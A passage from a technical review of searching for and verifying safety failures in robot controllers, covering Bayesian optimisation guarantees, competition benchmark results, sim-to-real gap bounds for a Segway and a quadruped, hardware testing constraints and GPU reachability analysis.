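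Searching a hundred parameters in 250 runs is probably easier than it looks. Placing the obstacle too far away at any step makes the car brake later, so most of the parameters change the score in the same direction.

### When an empty search counts as verification

The theorem in the paper concerns the opposite outcome, in which the search finds no counterexample. Suppose that the noise is of a well-behaved kind with scale $\sigma$, and that a number $B_i$ is an upper limit on the complexity of condition $i$. Choose an acceptable probability of error $\delta$ and set

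$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = \sum_i B_i + 4\sigma\sqrt{1 + \ln(1/\delta) + \sum_i I_i},$$

where $I_i$ measures how much information the runs so far have provided about condition $i$. If the combined lower bound is then positive at its lowest point, the specification holds for every permitted setting with probability at least $1-\delta$. This covers the settings that nobody has simulated.

The function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) measures its complexity. The RKHS is the set of functions that can be built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps. A single bump of height 0.8 has a norm of 0.8. Functions that are tall or change abruptly have large norms.

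The lower bound is reliable only if this limit is high enough, which data can never confirm, though they can show that it is too low. Suppose that in the drone example, gusts at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds both lead to a score of 0.8. For a gust at 1.25 seconds, the model predicts 0.82 with a standard deviation of only 0.044. If the tester assumes a norm of at most 2, the lower bound there is about 0.74 and the drone looks safe. But if the controller reacts badly to gusts at almost exactly 1.25 seconds and the real score is −0.2, the norm is at least 23. The tester could not tell this from the two runs, because they are compatible with any norm above 0.82.

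In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) examined the same assumption in SafeOpt, a method for tuning a machine without trying dangerous settings. They argue that limits on the norm are very hard to derive from reasonable prior knowledge. As far as they know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used rules of thumb for the confidence bounds, and had therefore lost the theoretical guarantee. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes deriving a limit from typical engineering knowledge as currently impossible, and reports that wrong limits caused significant safety violations in numerical experiments. SafeOpt has a different purpose from Ghosh and colleagues' search, but the objection applies to both because both guarantees need a limit on the norm.

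A tester who chooses a very high limit to be safe needs runs that are close together. Suppose two conditions have limits of 5 each, $\sigma$ is 0.1, $\delta$ is 5% and the information terms add up to 20. Then $\sqrt{\beta}$ is about 12, so verifying a setting with a predicted score of 0.5 requires a standard deviation below 0.042. *PACSBO* (2024) describes the same dilemma in safe tuning, where a high limit makes the method overcautious and a low one makes it unsafe. It estimates the norm from data instead. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) also estimates the norm from data, deliberately overestimating it, and proves a safety guarantee for its algorithm. With these methods, the tester doesn't need to know the limit but relies on assumptions about how well the norm can be estimated from the data, which may miss a narrow dip between runs.

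Fiedler and colleagues suggest basing safety guarantees on a Lipschitz constant instead, which is an upper bound on how fast the score can change. If the drone's score changes by at most 0.5 for each second that the gust's timing shifts, a score of 0.8 rules out failure for gusts up to 1.6 seconds earlier or later. Engineers can interpret such a rate physically, but it may be very large for a learned controller. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, as in the first section's example, it is 131 times larger after 100 steps. A run that clears the limit by 0.8 m then rules out failure only for starting positions within 6 mm of its own.

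The theorem also needs a suitable kernel. Every function in the space of the kernel above is perfectly smooth, so a score with a jump has no finite norm, and no limit $B_i$ can be correct. Jumps are common in robotics, for instance when a slightly different push makes an arm catch on the edge of a table. Programs also often adjust the kernel's settings to fit the scores during the search, but the theorem assumes a fixed kernel.

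Finally, it requires the program to find the lowest point of the combined bound over the whole range. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a gradient-free global search called DIRECT, or many local searches from random starting points. If these miss the lowest point, a positive value elsewhere does not prove that the bound is positive everywhere. Georgiou, Jungen and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Global Optimization of the Acquisition Function in Bayesian Optimization*, leave open whether to solve this step exactly. A small error in this step only gives a search a slightly worse choice of run, but it can invalidate a verification result.

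Ghosh and colleagues' experiments report only counterexamples. None of them ends with a verified controller.

### What grows with the runs and what grows with the dimensions

Computing an exact Gaussian process for $n$ runs means solving a system of $n$ equations, which takes roughly $n^3/3$ operations. At ten billion operations a second, this takes less than a millisecond for 200 runs. For 100,000 runs, it takes more than nine hours and needs 80 GB of memory for the table $K_n$ alone. A program can add a single run to an existing model with less computation, but it must repeat the full calculation whenever it adjusts the kernel. For the few hundred runs of a typical search, the simulator is almost certain to take longer than the model.

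*Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) reduces computation by dividing the data among several small models and combining their predictions. Together, ten models with 100 runs each take a hundredth of the operations of one model with 1,000 runs.

The number of runs needed to cover the space is a much harder problem. If a tester divides the range of each parameter into five parts and does one run in every cell, the reacher's six parameters require $5^6 = 15{,}625$ runs. At 30 seconds a run, that takes 5.4 days. With ten parameters, there are 9.8 million cells, and covering them takes about nine years. Faster model updates would not reduce the number of runs. Several computers could share the work, but each further parameter multiplies it by five.

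Dividing each parameter's range into five parts may be too fine for a parameter that hardly affects the score, and far too coarse for one that affects it abruptly. A Gaussian process can exploit the first case if its kernel has a separate length scale for each parameter. Without prior knowledge of how the parameters affect the score, showing that no failure exists requires evidence from the whole parameter space.

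These numbers limit proof by coverage, but finding a single failure can be far easier. If failures take up 1% of the space, random testing needs 100 runs on average to find one, however many parameters there are. Failures that require several conditions at once can be much rarer. If all six of the reacher's parameters had to lie in one particular fifth of their ranges, the failures would fill just one of the 15,625 cells. Bayesian optimisation could still find them quickly if the scores fell steadily towards that cell, but scores that were flat everywhere else would give it no guidance.

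*Part-X* tries to obtain a guarantee without treating all cells alike. It repeatedly divides the parameter space, fits local Gaussian processes, and concentrates on regions where the sign of the score is still unclear. It then estimates the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may occur. According to *Part-X*, the main reason falsification has not been used in certification is that most methods offer no guarantee after a finite number of runs. *Part-X* requires only that the score be locally continuous, which is a much weaker condition than a known norm, but it provides a statistical estimate and not a proof.

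### Corners, embeddings and trust regions

Even before Ghosh and colleagues' paper, *Testing Cyber-Physical Systems through Bayesian Optimization* (2017) used random embeddings to reduce the number of dimensions. The search works with a few artificial variables, say ten, which a fixed random matrix converts into all the original parameters. If only a few combinations of parameters affect the score, a random ten-dimensional slice of the space has a good chance of containing a failure. In the braking-car experiment, though, Ghosh and colleagues got worse results the more they compressed the parameters.

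Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues criticise embeddings for two reasons in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (2022). Nobody knows in advance how many artificial variables a problem needs, and the conversion often produces values outside the permitted ranges. The program then moves these values to the nearest limit, so it tests the edges of the space far too often.

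A 2025 journal study by Ramezani and colleagues compares other ways of handling many dimensions. TuRBO fits its model only within a trust region, a box around the best run so far. The box doubles in size after repeated improvements and halves when the search stops improving. If it becomes too small, the search restarts with a new box. Another method, πBO, lets the tester specify where failures seem likely. The researchers used it to favour the edges of each dimension's range, and this preference fades as runs accumulate.

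They compared these with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, a line search that looks for low scores along random lines, and a model-free method that alternates between corners of the search space and random points. The benchmarks included a car's automatic transmission, a line of five cars, an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, and a neural network that positions a levitating magnet. Each method had 20 attempts per specification, with up to 1,000 runs per attempt. The table gives average success rates, calculated from the published results.

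| Method | 13 easy specifications | 11 hard specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Corners and random points | 100% | 9% |
| Ordinary Bayesian optimisation | 97% | 16% |
| πBO, favouring edges | 93% | 40% |
| Line search | 91% | 65% |
| TuRBO with lower confidence bound | 79% | 80% |

Ramezani and colleagues sorted the specifications by whether a simple method without a model could falsify them easily, so the first row of the table mostly reflects that sorting, and the other rows are more informative. In a space with many dimensions, an ordinary Gaussian process is least certain near the edges, because nearly every edge is far from any run, so the acquisition function keeps choosing points there. This works very well if the failure lies in a corner and very badly otherwise, while the reverse is true of a trust region.

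For the levitating magnet, the number of parameters was a poor guide to how hard failures were to find. With twelve parameters, ordinary Bayesian optimisation falsified the specification in all 20 attempts, after 283 runs on average, while TuRBO with the lower confidence bound succeeded in only two. With three parameters, no method beat the line search's 45% success rate, because the failures occupied a small region near the boundary.

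One transmission specification is also hard, but for a different reason. It concerns which gear the car is in at certain times. A gear is either right or wrong, so large areas of the space have exactly the same score, which gives the model no slope to learn from. No method succeeded in more than 45% of attempts, and testing corners and random points succeeded in 30%.

Ramezani and colleagues also compared acquisition functions within TuRBO. Probability of improvement chooses the setting most likely to score below a target $\tau$. This probability is $\Phi\big((\tau - m)/s\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the drone after two runs, with a target of 0, the probability is 30% for a gust at 3 seconds, 27% at 0 seconds and 24% at 2 seconds, so the rule again chooses 3 seconds. Thompson sampling draws one random function compatible with the data and chooses its lowest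 point.

On the hard specifications, the lower confidence bound succeeded in 80% of attempts and Thompson sampling in 76%. Probability of improvement reached 75% or 70%, depending on the target. These averages are close, but the results differed widely on one specification of the five cars with 40 parameters. The lower confidence bound falsified it in 95% of attempts, Thompson sampling in 45%, and probability of improvement with a target of 0 in none. *Bayesian Optimisation Using Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models with Uncertainty Calibration* likewise obtained its best overall results with a lower confidence bound, on 47 general test functions unrelated to robots.

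These comparisons concern searching, and verification needs much wider bounds. Ramezani and colleagues multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{0.125\ln(2j+1)}$ after $j$ runs, which is 0.87 after 200 runs. The verification example above needed a factor of about 12. A team that wants both a fast search and the guarantee would have to compute the bounds once with each factor, and the bounds from the larger factor would probably still be negative when the search ended.

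All these acquisition functions account for only the next run. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026) finds this good enough in most cases, but suggests that planning several runs ahead can help when very few trials are possible, as may happen on a physical robot.

### Rival searches in the 2026 competition

The ARCH workshop also holds a yearly competition for falsification tools. In the 2026 round (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, 2026), each tool had ten attempts at each requirement and up to 1,500 runs per attempt. The organisers replayed the submitted counterexamples independently where they could.

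The table shows some results for the automatic transmission, whose controller is conventional, not learned. ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimisation, while CRLFal uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that chooses the throttle and brake inputs. The numbers in brackets are the average number of runs per successful attempt.

| Requirement | Random testing | ConBO-LS | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|
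| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (31) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 of 10 (8) | 10 of 10 (10) | 10 of 10 (21) |
| First gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 1 of 10 (923) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (41) |
| Fourth gear, once engaged, lasts 2.5 s | 3 of 10 (932) | 6 of 10 (1,008) | 10 of 10 (23) |
| At low engine speed, car stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 of 10 (251) | 9 of 10 (545) | 10 of 10 (53) |
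| At low engine speed, car stays below 65 for 20 s | 10 of 10 (185) | 10 of 10 (249) | 10 of 10 (35) |

ConBO-LS clearly beat random testing only for fourth gear. Its results date from 2025 because its developers submitted no new ones. It shared 1,500 runs among all ten transmission requirements, while the other tools had 1,500 for each, but this explains little because a tester can also score every random run against all ten. A better explanation is that ConBO-LS starts with 100 samples spread over the space before optimising, so it found the easiest failures much as random testing does. The tools could also describe the throttle and brake signals differently, which changes the space they search.

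Given these results and those of Ramezani and colleagues, it makes sense to start with random runs and corners if the simulator is fast. They need no model, and a hundred computers can run them at once. If they find no failures, their scores can serve as starting data for Bayesian optimisation.

CRLFal probably succeeds largely because it receives a signal during each run about how the current behaviour contributes to a violation, whereas Bayesian optimisation receives one score when the run ends. With up to 100 runs per attempt, CRLFal found a counterexample in all ten attempts for each requirement in the table. However, it used a fixed input format that the other two methods didn't have to follow here, so the comparison is not exact.

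Another competitor, ForeSee, combines two searches. A tree search chooses which part of the specification to target, and an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES then looks for inputs that violate it. CMA-ES tests a group of candidates, keeps the best, and shifts and stretches the next group towards them. Because ForeSee works on one part at a time, it does not compare engine revolutions with road speed, which avoids the problem of units that remains in Ghosh and colleagues' method. ForeSee found violations of the 120 speed limit in eight of ten attempts and of both gear requirements in all ten, averaging 34 runs for first gear and 40 for fourth.

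## A Segway simulator and a walking robot: extending the search to hardware

The searches in the previous section ran in simulators, where a crash does no damage. On a physical robot, every run takes real time, and a search that finds a failure may break the machine. Akella and colleagues warned in 2021 that applying such a search directly to a real system might take too many runs to be practical. They proposed finding the worst case in the simulator and using the real system only to measure how wrong the simulator is.

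### Subtracting the gap

The method uses two searches. One looks for the conditions in which the simulated robot has its lowest robustness value. The other looks for the conditions in which the simulator and the real system differ most. As with the racing car and its model, the tester then subtracts the largest difference from the lowest simulated value:

$$\min_w \rho_{\text{real}}(w) \;\ge\; \min_w \rho_{\text{sim}}(w) \;-\; \max_w g(w),$$

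where $w$ stands for the environment parameters and $g(w)$ is the sim-to-real gap under those conditions. If the worst simulated value is 0.30 and the largest gap is 0.12, the real value is at least 0.18 under all permitted conditions, so the specification holds. If the largest gap is 0.35, the bound is −0.05 and there is no guarantee. The robot may still be safe, because its real value could be anything from −0.05 upwards.

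The bound can be very loose because it subtracts the largest gap from the lowest simulated value, even if they occur under different conditions. Suppose a robot scores 0.30 on carpet in the simulator, with a gap of 0.05, and 0.80 on tiles, with a gap of 0.35. The real values are then at least 0.25 and 0.45, so the robot is safe on both floors, but the bound is 0.30 − 0.35 = −0.05.

### A Segway and its noisy copy

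Akella and colleagues tried the method on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. It had to drive to the middle of a square field within 15 seconds without ever leaning more than 0.95 radians (54 degrees) from the vertical. The robustness value was therefore 0.95 minus the largest lean, in radians, during the run. The searches varied only the two coordinates of the starting position.

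The "true" system in this experiment was the same simulator with random errors in the starting position, heading and lean, rather than a physical machine. Both versions use the same equations for the wheels, motors and ground, so the experiment gives little idea of how large the gap to a real Segway would be.

The search in the simulator gave a worst value of 0.46, and the search for the gap gave 0.38. Akella and colleagues subtracted a further 0.08 to allow for variation between runs from the same starting position. This left no margin (0.46 − 0.38 − 0.08 = 0), with a stated probability of at least 84%. The indirect method took 128 tests. Searching the "true" system directly took 385 tests and gave a bound of 0.31, with a stated probability of at least 92%.

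Most of the loss came from allowances rather than the gap itself. Working back from the settings gives a score of 0.71 for the last simulated run and a last measured gap of 0.27. Allowances for noise and stopping the searches at finite precision took off another 0.36, and variation between runs took off the remaining 0.08.

The bounds are also weaker than they seem. They apply to the average score from a given starting position, minus a fifth of the standard deviation. Akella and colleagues subtract this fraction because a system can have a positive average and still fail in most runs. But they also limit all scores to between −0.05 and 0.75, so a complete fall counts as only slightly negative. Suppose that from one starting position the Segway falls in 45% of runs and scores 0.75 in the rest. The average is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so subtracting a fifth of the standard deviation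 leaves 0.31. Even the direct bound can't rule out a starting position from which the Segway falls in nearly half of runs, and a bound of 0 can't rule out one from which it falls in 85%.

Like Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee, the 84% and 92% probabilities rely on a theorem that requires an upper limit on the unknown function's norm, a measure of its complexity. With a kernel in its usual form, a function's norm is at least as large as its largest value. Akella and colleagues assumed a norm of at most 0.2 for the simulator's scores, although their own result puts those scores at 0.46 or more. Unless they rescaled the kernel or the scores, the two probabilities do not follow from the theorem.

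### Three hundred pairs of runs

Measuring the gap takes paired runs, and one run in each pair is on the true system, even though Akella and colleagues describe their bound as not requiring direct tests of that system.

*Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* used 300 pairs of simulated and real runs to extend a simulated result to a physical Segway. The controller, a conventional one that plans ahead with a model, drove the Segway to one cell of a grid and then switched to another. The specification required the lean to stay below 0.7 radians for 10 seconds. The search varied both cells and the time of the switch, and after about 125 simulated runs it settled on a worst robustness value of 0.225. The simulated and real leans differed by at most 0.125 radians in 95% of the pairs. Since 0.225 is larger than 0.125, the researchers concluded that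 the real Segway meets the specification with a probability of at least 95% under any of the permitted conditions.

The 300 pairs do not support so strong a conclusion. The paper's theorem requires the 95% to hold separately under each set of conditions, but the pairs establish it only for the mixture of conditions in the sample. If 4% of the conditions always produced a gap of more than 0.125, the sample would probably still pass, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply to those conditions.

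As a check, the researchers ran the worst simulated case seven times on the real Segway, and it stayed within the limit every time. Seven successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 35% at 95% confidence.

As with the racing car, the real runs could also serve as a direct test. If the Segway stayed within its limit in all 300 runs, they bound its failure rate at 1% for conditions like those in the sample, a tighter bound than the 5% from the subtraction. The subtraction is worth doing only if it covers conditions that random runs would rarely include, which requires the gap to be small in those conditions too.

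The 2021 method tries to do this by searching for the largest average gap instead of sampling gaps at random. It needs no assumption about how often each set of conditions occurs, but it depends on the Gaussian process making accurate predictions for untested conditions.

### A walking robot on four surfaces

*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) applied the method to a physical Unitree A1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The controller was again conventional and computed its commands by solving an optimisation problem. The search treats the controller as a black box, so a neural network could replace it.

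The test checks how well the robot follows a commanded speed. In the first half-second, the robot must not exceed that speed by more than a set amount. For the following second, its speed must stay within a set range around the commanded speed. The robustness value is the smallest margin across both periods. The search varied only the commanded speed, from 0.2 backwards to 0.3 forwards (presumably in metres per second).

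This version measures the gap as the difference between the real and simulated robustness values. The Segway studies compared the motions themselves, which works only if a small difference in motion can't change the robustness value by much. Comparing robustness values avoids this restriction and ignores differences in motion that are irrelevant to the specification.

Akella and colleagues repeated the simulator search 120 times, using six different limits on the norm, to check that it gives consistent results. The worst values it found all lay within 0.009 of one another. This agreement is reassuring about the search program, although the 120 searches could all have missed the same narrow dip. The test was also easy, because it varied only one parameter and ran in a simulator.

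They then searched for the largest gap on four surfaces: a laboratory floor, grass, sand and a stone ramp with a slope of about 4 degrees. The gap was smallest in the laboratory (0.105) and largest on the ramp (0.127), where the robot was walking backwards. The gaps on grass and sand were almost the same. The text does not give the total number of hardware runs.

The worst value in the simulator was only 0.014, so the bound was 0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091 for the laboratory and −0.113 for the ramp. Any gap above 0.014 would have ruled out a guarantee. Akella and colleagues write that the real robot should therefore be expected to fail on every surface, but a negative lower bound doesn't imply this. Given the same two numbers, the real worst value in the laboratory could be anything up to about 0.14.

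In the hardware runs, the robot failed in the laboratory at the highest forward speed, scoring −0.045 because it could not hold the commanded speed. Akella and colleagues think this was probably because the battery's voltage dropped as it lost charge, which weakened the motors over time. On the other surfaces the robot failed by slipping, and the search led to two failures that they call catastrophic.

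The gap search was therefore useful for finding failures, at least with one parameter. It won't always be, because the largest gap and the worst real score can occur under different conditions. For example, the gap is also large when a robot does far better on grass than its simulator predicts.

### Choosing between a cheap test and an expensive one

Subtracting a single worst gap wastes the information that the simulator may be accurate under some conditions and wrong under others. Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation models the gap as a function of the conditions instead. In *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, Shahrooei and colleagues relate a cheap simulator to an expensive one by

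$$\rho_{\text{expensive}}(w) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{cheap}}(w) + g(w),$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that the program estimates from the runs, and $g$ is a Gaussian process of its own. A cheap run therefore also changes the prediction for the expensive simulator, as long as $\eta$ is not close to zero.

Before each test, the program chooses both the conditions and the simulator. It estimates how much each possible run would reduce its uncertainty about which conditions give the slow simulator's lowest score, and divides this by the run's computing time. Suppose a slow run takes 5 units of time and would provide 0.6 bits of information, while a fast run takes 1 unit and would provide 0.2 bits. The program chooses the fast run, because it provides 0.2 bits per unit of time instead of 0.12. If the simulators agreed so poorly that a fast run provided only 0.05 bits, the program would choose the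 slow one.

Shahrooei and colleagues tested this on learned controllers for CartPole, the mountain car and a spacecraft landing on the Moon. They made the "fast" simulator from the slow one, either by adding noise to its states or by rounding them to two decimal places. The table compares the results with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the slow simulator alone. The worst scores are averages over ten experiments.

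| Task | Environment parameters | Version of cheap simulator | Reduction in expensive runs | Worst score found | Worst score, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | noisy | 20% | −0.102 | −0.099 |
| CartPole | 7 | rounded | 10% | −0.102 | −0.099 |
| Mountain car | 5 | noisy | 24% | −0.054 | −0.051 |
| Mountain car | 5 | rounded | 12% | −0.054 | −0.051 |
| Lunar lander | 4 | noisy | 23% | −0.362 | −0.551 |
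| Lunar lander | 4 | rounded | 20% | −0.492 | −0.551 |

These savings are modest. Replacing a high-fidelity run with a low-fidelity one saves 4 of its 5 units, so 10% to 24% fewer high-fidelity runs reduce the total by 8% to 19%. The 5-to-1 ratio is also an assumption, since adding noise to a simulator doesn't make it five times faster. In the lunar lander task, the ordinary search found a clearly more serious failure, and the difference was greatest with the noisy simulator. A tester looking for the most serious failure would have done better with the ordinary search.

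A physical robot could replace the high-fidelity simulator. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* cites work by Marco and colleagues, who combined a simulator with a physical system in this way to tune a controller. The savings could be larger with a robot, because each run may cost hundreds of times as much as a simulated one.

But the method relies on a correlation between low-fidelity and high-fidelity results, which may break down where the failures are. The racing car's simulator returned every laser ray, so it would have given good scores for corridors in which the real car crashed. A single constant $\eta$ also assumes that the two levels are related in the same way everywhere. If a simulator models carpet well but ignores slipping on wet tiles, $g$ has to account for the difference, and the program can learn this only from runs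 on wet tiles. Shahrooei and colleagues leave more complicated relationships to future work.

### One robot, one run at a time

Engineers have been running Bayesian optimisation on physical machines since 2007, mostly to tune controllers. In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) reviewed 110 controller-tuning studies with hardware experiments, including 28 on walking and other kinds of locomotion. Tuning means trying different controller settings on the machine to find those that perform best, whereas a failure search keeps the controller fixed and looks for the conditions in which it performs worst.

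The vast majority of these studies optimise fewer than ten parameters, while research on high-dimensional Bayesian optimisation in simulation typically deals with more than 100. The number is small partly by design. Stenger and colleagues explain that engineers choose a controller structure with only a few parameters to tune, which is why tens of experiments can be enough. A tester has less freedom to limit the search, because the floor, the lighting, the load, the battery and the people nearby all vary whether or not the search includes them, and the result doesn't cover any that are left out.

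Usually only one copy of the physical system is available, so tests can't run in parallel, and resetting the robot can take much longer than the test itself. Suppose it takes three minutes to put a real Segway back in place, check it and start the next test. The 385 tests of the direct search would then take 96 minutes of driving and 19 hours of resetting, or more than two and a half working days. The 128 tests of the indirect method would take about seven hours. Akella and colleagues measured this reduction in tests in a simulator, but it matters far more on hardware.

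Changing a commanded speed between runs takes a moment, while laying a different floor may take an hour. An ordinary acquisition function does not account for this difference. Stenger and colleagues describe methods that include the time needed to switch settings. A tester can also simply finish all the runs on one floor before changing it, but must then choose some runs with less information.

The robot changes during the search as its batteries run down, its joints wear and its motors heat up, so an early score may no longer describe it. Time-varying Bayesian optimisation deals with this by giving old runs less weight in the Gaussian process, or by deleting them. Both remedies reduce the already small number of useful runs. Changes in the robot can also be mistaken for effects of the variables being tested. If the A1 had started each search with a full battery and tried high speeds last,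 part of the effect of the battery would have appeared as an effect of speed.

Testers can't set some conditions at all. Akella and colleagues divide the A1's environment into disturbances that the tester can choose and unknown ones that simply occur, and the battery's voltage was among those they didn't choose. Outdoors, the wind and a passer-by's decision to step in front of the robot belong in the same group. Contextual Bayesian optimisation partly solves this problem for tuning by measuring a condition, such as the air temperature, before each run and then choosing the best controller settings for it. In a failure search, however, the program has to choose the condition itself. If it selects a crosswind of 12 m/s from the left, the tester has to wait for one, build a wind tunnel or settle for a simulated gust.

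Tests involving people are also harder to run on hardware. A simulated pedestrian can walk into the robot's path a thousand times, but no responsible tester would ask a volunteer to do that. A dummy on a rail can replace the volunteer, though it won't react to the robot as a person would.

### Looking for failures without breaking the robot

A tuning search tends to become gentler on the robot over time because it moves towards settings that work well. In a failure search, more of the runs end in falls or collisions as the model improves, and the reacher experiments suggested that many of these may show the same fault. If one fall in twenty breaks a leg, fifty similar falls will break two or three. The repaired robot may then behave differently, so that some earlier results no longer apply.

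Safe Bayesian optimisation, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, seems to offer a solution. The tester supplies at least one setting known to be safe. The program then tries only settings for which the pessimistic end of its prediction still satisfies the specification, and extends this safe region as results come in. Stenger and colleagues list applications to quadcopters, legged robots and other machines.

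The drone example from the previous section shows why a safe search doesn't help to find failures. After one run, with a gust at 1 second and a score of 0.8, the ordinary search jumped to 4 seconds and then found the failure at 3 seconds. With the same model, a safe search could at first try only gusts within about 0.39 seconds of the known one. It would then move outwards gradually and, if its model is right, stop before 3 seconds, so it would miss the failure. It would also never test gusts at 4 seconds, which are harmless, because the failure lies in between.

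A safe search provides a region in which the controller probably works, which can be valuable. But the tester can't tell whether the robot would fail outside that region or the model is just too uncertain there. The search also isn't certain to be safe, because engineers usually set its confidence bounds by the rules of thumb described in the previous section.

Methods that allow a fixed number of violations during the search are closer to what a tester needs. Stenger and colleagues describe such methods, and studies have applied them to robots. A team with three spare legs could permit three falls and have the program save them for the most informative runs. However, these methods were designed to tune controllers, with violations as an unwanted side effect, and would have to be adapted for a search in which violations are the intended result.

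Testers can also stop each run before any damage occurs. This protects the robot but interferes with the score. If a supervisor catches a Segway when it leans 0.8 radians, the run has a robustness value of 0.15 under the 0.95-radian limit and counts as safe, although the Segway was about to fall. Tuning methods have the same difficulty with aborted runs. Some assign them a fixed penalty, and others use a pessimistic prediction from the model. A fixed penalty can create an artificial jump in the scores, which a Gaussian process models badly.

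The tester can also search for near misses by using a stricter specification. For example, the search could look for leans of more than 0.5 radians, which the Segway can still correct. The A1 could likewise violate its specification without falling, by walking slightly too slowly. But the search still ended in two catastrophic failures, so this kind of specification doesn't protect the robot by itself.

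Innes and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Automated Testing with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotic Controllers*, developed a method that suits such a search. They want to know where a controller fails, where it is close to failing and where it is consistently safe, so they try to predict the score accurately over the whole range of conditions. Their program starts with 50 runs spread evenly over the range. It then chooses each new run where the model's uncertainty is large or where its predictions have been poor. To estimate the prediction error at a past run, it leaves that run out, refits the model and compares the prediction with the actual score. It assumes that nearby conditions have similar errors.

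They tested the method on three tasks with a simulated robot arm, including one where a learned controller slides an object. With up to 200 runs, the method predicted the scores at 1,000 test points consistently better than a model built from random or evenly spaced runs. A tester can use the resulting map to choose hardware runs near the predicted boundary between success and failure and approach it gradually, though the real boundary may be somewhere else.

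For a team with one robot, the most efficient use of hardware time is probably to replay failures that a simulator search found, starting with the mildest. Twenty counterexamples with three attempts each make 60 runs, which take just over three hours with the Segway's 15-second runs and three-minute resets. A failure that recurs on the robot is confirmed without a statistical argument. If none recurs, the team has learned something about the simulator but still doesn't know about failures that occur only on the real robot.

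## Verification inside the control loop: meeting the robot's deadlines

A robot controlled at 50 Hz has 20 milliseconds (ms) for each decision. If a reachable set takes 200 ms to compute, ten decisions have passed by the time the result arrives, and a robot moving at 3 m/s has travelled 60 cm. The program could start its calculation from the robot's position 200 ms ahead, but that position isn't known exactly, so the start set would have to include every place the robot might reach by then. A larger start set makes the result looser.

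Reading the sensors and running the network also take up part of the 20 ms. The result has to arrive on time at every step, so a good average is not enough. Fang and Chou (2026), in *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis*, compute new control policies for a four-legged robot with 61 state variables and a humanoid with 75 in 34 ms on average. That is fast for robots of this size, but too slow for the 20 ms deadline of a 50 Hz loop.

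Checking plans instead of individual commands leaves more time for verification. If a planner revises the path ten times a second and a faster controller follows it, each revision can take up to 100 ms.

### Sets that fit a graphics card

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, developed the program DiffReach for this purpose. It bounds the states after one step and starts the next step from those bounds, a procedure that *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) also describes. DiffReach is fast because of the way it stores the sets of states.

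Each set is a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an error interval. Graphics cards work best on tables of fixed size, so DiffReach keeps only the linear part of the polynomial, with an optional term for some of the curvature over time. For twelve state variables, the linear part has 156 coefficients, while twelve polynomials of degree 5 would have more than 74,000.

To bound the neural network, DiffReach uses CROWN, a method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. CROWN works backwards from the output, so its bounds take account of how later layers use each neuron. DiffReach forces the two functions to have the same slope:

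$$W x + \underline{b} \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; W x + \overline{b}.$$

The command is then a linear function of the state plus an interval. This sum is itself a Taylor model, so DiffReach can insert it straight into the physics without losing the connection between state and command. According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined the two methods, including CROWN-Reach, typically converted the set to a box when passing it from one method to the other.

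Suppose a robot is within 10 cm of a line, and its controller commands a sideways velocity within 1 cm/s of $-2x$ per second, where $x$ is the robot's signed distance from the line. The robot holds each command for 0.1 seconds. If the calculation tracks how velocity depends on position, the new position is $0.8x$ plus or minus 0.1 cm, so the robot is within 8.1 cm of the line. If the calculation uses a box, which keeps only separate ranges for position and velocity, the velocity could be up to 21 cm/s in either direction at any position, and the bound grows to 12.1 cm.

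Shen and Chou ran all their calculations on one high-end graphics card. For 128 start sets and ten steps of a network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as the ordinary CROWN method. DiffReach's sets were slightly larger, because ordinary CROWN bounds all the steps jointly. On a quadcopter, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach, but up to 95% of immrax's sets became infinitely large.

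The next table compares DiffReach's sets with the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. The simulations can miss extreme states, so the ratios may overstate how loose the sets are.

| Simulated system | State variables | Motion covered | Computing time | Width compared with simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six coupled quadcopters | 72 | 2 s | 198 ms | 1.4 times |
| Ten-joint arm | 40 | 1 s | 53 ms | 1.8 and 2.0 times |
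| Ten-joint arm, start set in 512 pieces | 40 | 1 s | 385 ms | 1.5 and 1.4 times |

The quadcopter figures are averaged over their positions, and the arm figures are for the two coordinates of its tip. The calculation for a single quadcopter took 140 ms, so having six times as many state variables increased the computing time by less than half. But none of these calculations would finish within 20 ms.

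### Choosing among plans

The planner generates many random action sequences and predicts where each would lead. DiffReach computes the reachable sets of all these candidates in parallel. The planner then gives each candidate the score

$$O = \text{task cost} + C\,\max(0,\,-G),$$

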